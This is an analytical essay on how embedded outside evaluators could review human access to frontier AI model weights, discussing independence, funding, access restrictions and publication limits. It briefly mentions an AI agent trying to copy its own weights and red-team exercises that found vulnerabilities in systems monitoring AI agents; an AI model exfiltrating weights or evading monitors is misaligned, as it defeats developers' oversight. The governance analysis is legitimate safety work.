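None of these descriptions mentions the security of weights. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the OpenAI scopes at length, and they are mostly about what models do. Apollo Research might come across an AI agent that tried to copy weights, but its work would not cover an engineer who copied them.

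Anthropic's programme leaves more room for this kind of review. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, and Anthropic's commitments include protecting weights. METR could therefore reasonably ask to see the approvals for weight access. Whether it has asked is not public. As of late November, METR's list of updates had no title about weight access or weight security.

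The resident assessors have produced no public results on weight access. Such work at OpenAI is also at an early stage. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work.

The closest results come from tests of the systems that monitor AI agents. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outside researchers attacked these systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that outsiders with inside access can find weaknesses the company missed. The same approach would suit the alerts that should go off when a person reads the weights.

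### New rules and products

An Illinois law on protecting weights takes effect on 1 January 2027. The AICPA's assurance offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, two of whose staff contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, dates from October 2026. Both could lead more developers to seek outside checks, but a check on weight security can still be a yearly sample of approvals. A developer could meet a general duty to protect weights with a sensible approval rule and never have anyone review an individual access. A law or an assurance standard would change the evidence on rare events only if it specified which events need a review, how soon and by whom, and required the developer to keep the records.

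### Independence under daily contact

A reviewer who looks into nine accesses a year may deal with the same engineer and manager each time. A reviewer who accepted "it was for the data centre move" in March is more likely to accept it again in April. Nine reviews by one person therefore give less assurance than nine independent checks. The developer could rotate reviewers or have a second reviewer recheck a few cases, as AICPA peer reviewers do with accounting firms' files.

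Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

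The point about revocable authority is stronger than the one about social ties, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Social ties matter more when the reviewer must judge whether an engineer's explanation is believable than when the question is factual, such as whether an approval came before access began.

Money also puts pressure on evaluators, as it does on service auditors, whose clients pay them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth over $5 billion. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding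 and independence.

### Outsiders with sensitive access

A thief could also gain access through any of the reviewers. This happened to METR on a small scale when attackers stole one of its access keys and used it for three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* puts the commercial value of the stolen use at about $600,000. The key was for public models, and METR found no evidence that the attackers reached sensitive information. But three weeks would be far too long if a stolen credential gave access to weights.

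Logs, tickets and interviews are enough to review weight access without reading the weights, so the developer can give the reviewer an account that cannot open the weight files. The logs are still sensitive, because they show where the weights are and whose approval a thief would need. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access, secure rooms and limits on how long auditors have access and how much they can retrieve. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames.

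Tight restrictions on assessors can make the review worthless, though. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read its internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo's duty to tell OpenAI would be a serious problem for reviews of weight access, because an engineer who wanted to report a shared approver account would have to do so with the company's knowledge.

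The scope of a review can also shrink after the work begins. In December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Nightingale researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

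### What assessors can publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in preset categories and decides what falls within them. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

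The OpenAI agreements also limit what assessors can publish. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. A similar rule for weight access would keep the most valuable unreleased models out of any public report. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Under that rule, an assessor who heard about a shared approver account would have to find it in the logs before publishing it, unless the company confirmed it.

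Developers have good reasons to keep the details of weight storage secret, but a few totals would reveal little. An assessor could publish the number of privileged accesses in a quarter, how many were reviewed within two days, how many lacked prior approval and how many remained unexplained.
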